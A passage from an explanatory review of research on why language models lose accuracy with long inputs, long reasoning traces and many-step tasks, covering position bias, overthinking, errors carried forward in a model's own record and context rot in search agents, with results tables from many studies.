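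Unlike dilution, this account can explain the loss that occurs even when filler is masked, since models never see such gaps in training. *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) is one of two studies that support it more directly. It found that GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B-Instruct got worse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although it describes both as trained on texts of up to 128,000. Gemini, trained on inputs of up to a million tokens, declined less. The paper concludes that developers should train a model on longer texts than it will have to handle, but the models also differed in many other ways.

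*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it follows one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through additional training on long texts. At first, the model assigned a much lower probability to the correct answer when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through an input of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank considerably as training continued.

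### The cost of a longer training window

Training on longer windows of text can make a model worse at some tasks. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of the training window. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same for all four model sizes.

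Their explanation is that a model has less need to store a fact in its parameters if the fact usually appears in the training context. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the same subject as the question. Models trained with more documents on the subject did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

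The researchers also trained the smaller models with updates limited to either the attention parts of the network or the feed-forward parts. The feed-forward parts process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's knowledge. Training only the attention parts made the models rely more on the documents, whether or not this helped. Training only the feed-forward parts made them more accurate without documents and less easily misled.

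These drawbacks concern what a model knows and how easily a wrong document misleads it. The pretraining tests used short questions without supporting text, so they don't show that a longer training window makes a model worse at using long inputs. The paper also acknowledges that the best window may depend partly on the length of the test questions, and the largest of these pretrained models was tiny by 2026 standards. But relying more on the context could be a disadvantage with retrieved documents, where misleading passages are common.

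### Changing attention inside a model

An attention pattern that accompanies wrong answers may not cause them. To find out, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the answers improve. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Found in the Middle* with two open models, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They first repeated the 20-passage test with Vicuna and found that it gave more attention to passages at the start and end, even when the passages were shuffled.

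They then treated the attention to each passage as the sum of two parts:

attention = relevance of the passage + bias of its position

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy passage in each position and measured how much attention it received. They then subtracted that amount from the attention a real passage received in the same position to estimate its relevance. When the right passage was in the middle of 20, ranking the passages by ordinary attention put it in the top three only 21% of the time, compared with 68% when ranking them by the corrected figure. The model's attention therefore contained usable information about which passage was relevant, but the effect of position obscured it.

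The researchers then redistributed the model's attention among the passages according to the corrected figures, keeping the total the same. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points when the right passage was in the middle, and the method beat ordinary attention in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because the text stayed the same, the change in attention must have caused the improvement.

Yu and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in Mistral-7B. In layers 2 to 8 only, they stopped the tokens of the requested pair from attending to anything before them, as if the pair stood first in the list. Attention to the pair rose in layers 15 to 20. Accuracy also rose, and became almost as high for pairs in the middle of the list as for pairs at the start. Giving the pair the position number of the first or last item worked less well. So the causal mask leaves traces of a token's position in the network's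 internal representations, and these traces affect later attention independently of the position encoding.

The researchers found that some of the roughly 4,000 numbers that represent each token rise or fall steadily with the token's position. They chose one such number in each model and reduced it, set it to zero or reversed its sign when computing the last token's attention in the middle layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on lists of 140 pairs, averaged over five positions.

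| Model | Unchanged | With one number rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.0 | 53.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 82.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 79.6 | 92.5 |
| MPT-30B | 50.7 | 65.9 |

Six of the eight models improved. Gemma's accuracy in the middle of the list rose from 62.4% to 97.6%. These gains may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Yu and colleagues used 100 examples of the same kind of task to choose which number to change. But accuracy also rose by up to 9.3 points on the 20-passage questions, which they had not used to make that choice. In Vicuna-7B, amplifying the number shifted attention towards the start of the list, while reversing its sign shifted it towards the end.

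Llama-2-13B lost 17 points, so the same kind of change can also make a model much worse. The method helped little on LongBench, a set of 16 more realistic long-text tasks, where no model's average rose by more than 1.3 points. Position bias may therefore have caused only a small part of these models' errors on realistic work. Yu and colleagues also note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already score almost perfectly on retrieval tests, which leaves little for such a correction to improve.

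Both methods correct for position, but neither tests whether dilution causes the losses that come with length. Multiplying all the attention scores by a factor that grows with input length could test this, because it would concentrate each head's weights on its highest-scoring tokens without changing the ranking. If dilution is the cause, accuracy on long inputs should recover. If accuracy stayed low even though the fact's weight had returned to its level in a short input, something other than dilution would have to be the cause.

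## Does a model's own long reasoning make it lose hold of the question?

Long reasoning sometimes leads a model away from a correct answer, but in the best-controlled experiments it corrected more answers than it spoiled. Those experiments covered only maths problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Much of the evidence for greater harm comes from comparing hard problems with easy ones, or from choosing the best point in a reasoning trace in hindsight. Reasoning may do more harm to how well a model uses images and follows simple instructions about the form of an answer, but it isn't clear that length is the cause.

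### Long traces and hard problems

Overthinking means continuing to reason after further reasoning has stopped improving the answer. Long traces are more often wrong, which is the simplest evidence that overthinking does harm. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces that the small model Nemotron-4B had written for AIME 2024, a maths contest for strong school students. When the traces were sorted into five groups by length, accuracy fell as length increased.

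The main objection is that hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so longer traces would be less accurate even if length did no harm. The same bias affects graphs of accuracy against the number of tokens written so far. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives an example with four unfinished traces, three of which have the right answer so far. When two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

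Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but an early mistake can still bias the comparison by making a trace both longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer. A stricter test stops a single trace partway, has the model answer, and compares that answer with the one it gives after more reasoning.

### Cutting a trace short

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace, added a sentence saying that the model had enough information, and had it answer. Of the problems it had solved with the full trace, the model still solved more than nine in ten when they kept 75%, about three quarters when they kept 50%, and nearly half when they kept 25%. It also solved some problems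 that it had got wrong with the full trace, and it solved more of these when more of the trace was removed.

In Han and colleagues' own figures, the model needed the second half of the trace for about a quarter of its correct answers, which undercuts their conclusion that the later steps contribute little. If a model solves 80% of problems with full traces, losing a quarter of those would lower its accuracy by 20 points, as much as correcting all its errors could raise it. The corrected answers also don't prove that the extra reasoning did harm, because a model whose answers vary between tries will sometimes be right on the second.

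*DyCon* (2026) reports that the correct answer typically first appears in the first third to half of a reasoning trace. The rest of the trace may be redundant, but a model can mention the correct answer before it has ruled out the alternatives.

### Correct answers that later change

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues reported much larger losses in *Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026). They made the model answer after every line of its reasoning trace and recorded whether any of these answers was correct. They call reasoning that continues after a correct answer "verbose" overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and "harmful" overthinking if the final answer is wrong.

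The table shows their results for two language models on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions and on AIME 2025. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The last column is the share of questions the model got wrong at the end, out of those it had right at some point.

| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some point | Correct answers later lost |
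|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, science | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 28% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 36% |
| InternS1, science | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 24% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 46% |

The number of attempts inflates these losses. Qwen3's traces for the science questions averaged 125 lines, so the researchers collected over a hundred answers from a typical trace and needed only one to be right. With four options, even five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain the losses, because in their image tests harmful overthinking was more common on questions with free-form answers (24% of solved questions) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). But the free-form questions may have been harder. Luck is unlikely to explain the AIME results, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but those results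 come from only 30 problems.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026), Guan, Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers at each stopping point, roughly every 256 tokens, to reduce the role of luck. Across six models, accuracy at the end of a trace was on average 9.03 points below its peak. The difference was 1.8 points on MATH-500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on programming tasks and 17.0 on GPQA.

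Choosing the highest point afterwards still exaggerates the loss. The traces averaged 8,281 tokens, which allows about 32 stopping points. If a model's true chance of being right stayed at 50% throughout, the best of 32 samples of 16 answers each would average about 75% correct, so accuracy would appear to fall by 25 points by the end. The error is smaller when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which may partly explain why the measured loss on MATH-500 was so small.

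### Continuing from a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in November 2026 by choosing the starting points without looking at how the traces ended. They checked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500 and used the first correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens as the starting point. The model then continued its reasoning four times from each of the 379 starting points. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%, a loss of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2).

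In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses came mainly from a few problems. In the 12 cases where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, continuations kept the correct one only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. Something about those problems seems to make the answer unstable, and extra length alone rarely makes the model lose a correct answer on other problems.

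The researchers then separated the two causes of falling accuracy in six models. The table shows changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The second column of figures shows the change within the same traces, and the third shows the change caused by traces finishing and leaving the group. The 7B model was tested on a slightly harder set of problems than the others.

| Model | Accuracy among unfinished traces | Same traces over time | Effect of traces finishing |
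|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, the traces that continued improved. Qwen3.5-2B, the only model from 2026, had the lowest share of traces that were right early but wrong at the end, at 1.9%. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the 1.5B model's continuing traces gained 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8, so a decline late in long traces remains possible.

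Given these results, early stopping could improve accuracy only slightly. Even stopping each trace at its best checkpoint, chosen using the correct answers, would have added only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens.

Caldarella and colleagues found much more harm than Zhou and colleagues, and harder questions don't obviously explain the difference. When Zhou and colleagues used olympiad problems, of which the 1.5B model solved only 48.8%, just 3.8% of traces lost an early correct answer. Much of the gap on GPQA probably arises because Caldarella and colleagues checked for answers more often and counted lucky guesses as correct. The AIME losses are harder to dismiss, but having larger models continue several times from their first correct answer on AIME problems would show whether the losses are real.

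### A correct solution inside the trace

In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (July 2025), Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif tested whether models accept a correct solution placed inside their own reasoning. They used AIME 2024 problems and three open models: versions of Llama 70B and Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and DeepScaleR-1.5B. They split each reasoning trace wherever the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively", inserted the full correct solution at one of these breaks as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

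All three models often wrote a great deal more after being given a correct solution, and some traces ended with a wrong answer. On one especially hard problem, none of the models confidently reached the right answer even when given the solution. In one case, a model wrote nearly 3,000 more tokens before settling on the supplied answer of 315, and it gave its limited time as a reason. The paper shows that models can reject a correct solution but not how often they do, because it reports token counts and individual cases without an overall rejection rate.

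Extra tokens after an inserted solution are weak evidence that the model disregarded it, because a careful solver would check a solution before accepting it. The researchers also introduced most of the inserted solutions with "Alternatively", which presents each as one option among several.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a false suggestion would mislead the model. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the wrong answer. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% it achieved without the false claim. Continued reasoning can therefore undo a false suggestion, but the same checking may lead the model to accept a true one late or not at all.

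Reasoning models can also notice that a question lacks necessary information and fail to act on it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from school maths problems, making them unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, yet it declined to answer only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which writes no long trace, used about 200 tokens whether or not the number was missing, and declined 46.9% of the time. Reasoning models often identified the gap early, then returned to the question repeatedly and guessed at what the user meant. Long reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since OpenAI's o1 declined 55.7% of the time, more often than GPT-4o.

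### Conclusions that do not match the trace

Models sometimes reason correctly but still give a wrong final answer. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an answer an "unfaithful conclusion" if it contradicts, ignores or only partly reflects the reasoning trace before it. For example, a model might correctly derive x = 5 and then conclude that x = 7.

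The researchers observed an omission of this kind when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the 24 game, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The model tried many combinations but listed only a small subset of them when they had it summarise its attempts. It could also lose track of attempts while reasoning. With the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, it tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 at least three times, getting 19 each time, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2).

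Caldarella and colleagues describe a model that contradicted its own explanation. Given a food web, it correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though its explanation stated that herring would increase. Neither paper measures how often final answers disagree with their reasoning traces, so we can't tell from these cases whether the problem grows with length. An omission matters most when readers see only the conclusion, because they can't tell from it that the model has left something out.

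### Images and instructions

Most of the maths problems above have short questions that the model can easily restate in its trace, but an image is harder to restate in full. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five tests of image perception, the reasoning models made more claims that the image didn't support. They also gave less attention to the image, and less still when their traces were longer.

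The researchers then changed the length of the traces directly, using token limits, prompts to continue, or adjustments to the model's internal representations. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on reasoning tasks. But the longest traces in the published curves had about 600 tokens, and adjusting internal representations may change more than length. The drop in attention to the image does not by itself show that the model uses the image less well, because any added text takes a share of attention.

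Reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions about the form of an answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 out of 14. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped with some requirements, such as valid formatting or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a word limit, or added an explanation that broke a rule, such as a ban on commas.

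Li and colleagues found that models usually gave less attention to the requirements while writing an answer if they had reasoned first, and that the drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse. However, the length of the reasoning did not correlate meaningfully with how well the models followed instructions. This is evidence against a simple overload account, in which each additional token of reasoning makes a model follow instructions slightly less well.

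Having the model review its first answer raised IFEval scores for 11 of the 14 models, but lowered scores for 10 of them on ComplexBench, whose instructions are more complicated. A later study, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), made a cleaner comparison by switching the built-in reasoning of five Qwen3 models on and off. It reports that reasoning changed which requirements the models broke, helping in some cases and hurting in others.

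Switching reasoning on and off in the same model isolates its effect better than comparing separately trained models, which differ in other ways too. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measured "warm restraint", a quality of conversation. Reasoning models scored far worse than separately trained chat models. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none got significantly worse with reasoning on and three got significantly better. The image results from Liu and colleagues may also reflect differences in training, because their reasoning models had extra training that the originals did not.

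### What reasoning gains

Reasoning raises accuracy considerably on hard problems. In results from Caldarella and colleagues, models scored 19 to 33 points higher with full reasoning traces than without reasoning, even counting the questions where they reached a correct answer and then lost it. The benefit depends on the task. On VMCBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, reasoning changed the accuracy of five models by between −0.6 and +2.0 points.

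Training can shorten traces without losing this benefit. Han and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on its own shortened traces and rewarded brief correct answers. On olympiad problems, its output shrank by 46.3% and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. Caldarella and colleagues tested two image models that were 66.6% and 66.3% accurate. The second, which its developers had trained to choose when to reason, wrote less than half as much as the first.

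Some newer models still write at length, however. In the olympiad tests by Rodionov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B wrote about three times as many tokens as Gemma 4 31B, with nearly the same accuracy. Brevity isn't always a good sign either, since the same tests showed that irrelevant text in the input can make models stop checking too soon.

### Accumulating and amplifying errors

Reasoning could go wrong over many steps even if the model keeps track of the question throughout. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model receives example inputs and outputs and must estimate the numbers that relate them. It learns from short worked solutions in which each step slightly improves an estimate. The researchers then apply the trained model repeatedly to its own estimates, for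 more steps than the worked solutions contained.

They distinguish two ways in which the estimate can drift away. Let z be the size of the drift after t steps, and h the amount that each step adds. In error accumulation, earlier drift stays as it is:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + h, so zₜ = h·t

In error amplification, each step also multiplies the earlier drift by a factor r greater than 1:

zₜ₊₁ = r·zₜ + h, so zₜ = h·(rᵗ − 1) / (r − 1)

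With h = 1 and r = 1.2, accumulation produces a drift of 10 after 10 steps and 20 after 20, while amplification produces 26 after 10 steps and 187 after 20. The squared error grows with the square of the number of steps under accumulation and exponentially under amplification. If r were below 1, each step would shrink the earlier drift, and the total would level off.

Training determines which of these happens. With very few worked steps to learn from, the model adds nearly the same amount each time, and errors accumulate. With somewhat more training but few examples in the context, it learns to build on its current estimate before it learns to correct that estimate, so it amplifies errors. With enough training, it keeps improving the estimate well beyond the length of the worked solutions. More training on reasoning can thus make long reasoning worse before it improves it. Experiments with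 fully trained attention models showed the same overall pattern, although the two kinds of failure were not clearly separate in the version closest to a real language model.

In this theory, the examples remain available at every step, so the errors don't come from forgetting the question. But the theory's model has access only to its latest estimate, whereas a language model has access to its whole trace and can detect a contradiction in it. The false-claim experiment by Zhou and colleagues roughly tests whether a real model amplifies or reduces an error. If the model had amplified the planted error, many continuations should have ended with the wrong answer given in the false claim. Only 5.0% did, so on most of those problems further reasoning reduced the error.

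## Is the damage done by the length of the record or by the number of steps?

In tasks where every step must be right, the number of steps accounts for much of the drop in accuracy, because a small chance of error at each step compounds even if the last step is no harder than the first. Mistakes already in the record also make many models more likely to err again. There is less evidence that length alone harms performance on long tasks, since few experiments have added neutral text while keeping the number of steps fixed.

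### What compounding alone predicts

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. With p at 99%, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and with p at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

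H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when accuracy per step is 99%, and about 693 when it is 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

Lower success on longer tasks is therefore not evidence of overload by itself. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks, and found that their falling accuracy fitted a pattern of small random errors adding up. Catching errors at each step can keep them from adding up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), separate agents each handled one step of the same puzzle, with a vote on every move, and completed over a million steps without a mistake.

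Current models still do worse as steps are added. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On 13-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra's score was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The score fell less when the model worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

Overload would mean that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the risk is roughly constant. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. A constant risk per minute of human work fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. If the risk were constant, each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls during a task.

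*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a set of tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk. In the first ten steps, 37% of the tasks fail, but only 25% of the remaining tasks fail in the next ten, because most of the hard tasks have already failed. The risk per step seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

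Repeated runs show how much success depends on the task and how much on chance. Zhao used them and found signs of a rising risk of failure in five frontier models. But the result rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in a newer METR release it depends on how the human completion times were obtained. Experiments that vary the length of the same task give more direct evidence.

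### Mistakes in the model's own record

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the task supplies both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (their numbers), any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

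Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first step right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just one early mistake carried forward.

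To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length has some effect. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. All these models got worse as the share of planted errors rose, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think a model learns in training to continue text in the way it began, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

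Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces for new turns did not refer back to earlier answers. Training for reasoning may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, or removing earlier reasoning traces from the context may help.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words at once. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, equivalent to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

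### Wrong attempts at the same problem

Reasoning models do worse on a problem when the record contains a failed attempt at it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in maths, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems first without any earlier solutions, and then with one or two wrong solutions in the context, which it had to check before writing its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two school maths contests, AIME and HMMT.

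| Model | AIME 2025, alone | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | HMMT 2025, alone | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
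| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The losses ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, though Cheng and colleagues summarise them as 10 to 20%. The researchers kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed (13 from AIME and 21 from HMMT), so the losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

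The extra text alone can't explain these losses, because correct drafts also lengthen the context but generally raised accuracy. The models' belief in the drafts doesn't fully explain the losses either, since accuracy on most tasks still dropped substantially when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. When the models themselves judged the draft wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

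In the 24 game, the models reused part of a wrong draft's structure even when generating a new answer. Any solution to the game can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so Cheng and colleagues could count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it.

This probably explains why reasoning protected models in the addition task but not here. A model can reuse the method from a failed solution because it is still working on the same problem, whereas an old running total gives it nothing to reuse when the next word arrives. Repeated revision can therefore lower accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its own previous attempt, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose steadily.

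When the model filtered or rewrote the drafts before using them, it recovered part of the loss, and sometimes all of it. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error raised its AIME 2024 score with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. But the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

### Removing past replies

If a model's own text can mislead it, deleting that text might help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations between people and chatbots. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

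Deleting the whole conversation made answers much worse, but deleting only the model's replies lowered quality modestly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full record, or better. One reason is that the model could answer 36.4% of the users' later messages without any earlier text.

The full record also introduced errors. In one conversation, the user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the old code, which caused a bug. An automated check found this kind of carry-over in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. Most often, the model kept using its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else.

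Huang and colleagues then tested whether length caused the carry-over. They took 96 replies with the three most common kinds of carry-over, replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new answers. The carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases.

This shows that the content of the old replies caused these errors. It doesn't show that length is harmless, because a model can't copy a bug from a deleted reply, however long the filler is, and the new answers could have been worse in ways the check didn't cover. Stronger evidence comes from school maths problems whose details the user revealed over several messages. Removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy lost in conversation.

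Deleting mistakes from the record is riskier for an agent, because its actions have effects outside the text and it may need to know about a past mistake to repair it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as a weekly menu, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the original record, these models filled in 50% of the next few items correctly. When the researchers rewrote the record to show the correct value being entered, but left the wrong one in the plan, the figure fell to 44%. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

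### Changing the record while keeping the steps

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to directly separate the effect of length from that of the number of steps. Nine models had to update account balances, track a variable or apply a series of edits to a short string, with 2 to 32 operations. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways and measured how quickly success declined as the number of operations doubled. The last column converts the published slopes into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

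| Version | What the model receives | Slope per doubling | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full record | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent turns and a carried-forward state | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Padded | All the operations in a single turn | −0.40 | 0.67 |

Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The compressed version gives this some support, because a shorter record should have slowed the decline if length were the cause, but the decline was steeper. However, compression also removed information, which may have hurt performance more than the shorter length helped, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length.

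The padded version spreads the operations over many turns but adds no neutral text around them, so it is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It shows that spreading out the operations does not steepen the decline, but the effect of surrounding them with neutral text remains untested. The experiment was also unlikely to reveal much about long records, because 32 short operations make a short text by current standards.

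In a separate task, agents used a search tool to follow a hidden chain of links. If the risk of failure were the same at each link, doubling the number of links would square the success rate. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67% of the time with 8 links but only 27% with 16, below the expected 45%. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% to 13%, far below the expected 76%. Compounding alone doesn't seem to explain these drops, although the figures look like fractions of only about 15 trials each.

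Mittal's general projections are less reliable. The paper gives an average accuracy of 61% per step and projects 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Most of the models tested were also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) kept the steps the same and added irrelevant text. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and state how many records it had seen. Without the added text, it made no counting errors in 20 runs. With an irrelevant block before each record, it miscounted in all 20 runs, but its copying and adding showed no clear decline.

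Total length can't explain the lost count. Each block disappeared from the context after its turn, so at step 100 the input had about 6,700 tokens with a block, compared with 5,900 without one. A run without blocks reached 6,700 tokens about 15 steps later and continued to step 400 without a counting error. The block probably did harm because it came between the last count and the next one.

Other evidence on added text is mixed. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), accuracy fell from 100% to 96.25% when about 1,200 tokens of inert padding were added, a drop that could be chance in a test of 80 decisions. Accuracy was only 75 to 80% with an earlier version of the padding, which happened to mention a new item by name. The survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which web agents' success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when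 the same task was part of a longer history, mainly because the agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. That history contained other web tasks, which can distract an agent as well as lengthen its context.

### Long searches

The strongest case for shortening the record comes from a study of web search. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models on questions that can take dozens of searches. As the record grew, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that they marked as uncertain, long before the context window was full. This also happened on questions that the same model usually solved in other attempts.

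These failures were more common in longer records and in records with more unsuccessful searches, even when the other factor was similar. But, as with long reasoning traces, harder questions could explain this pattern, so length and failed searches may not be what causes a model to stop. Asking the models to continue hardly helped. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, it reduced GLM-4.7's rate of such failures only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

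Changing the record helped more. The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp, as percentages of attempts except for the tool calls.

| Treatment of the record | Correct | Average tool calls | Gave up, or uncertain and wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| Keep only the last tool result at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
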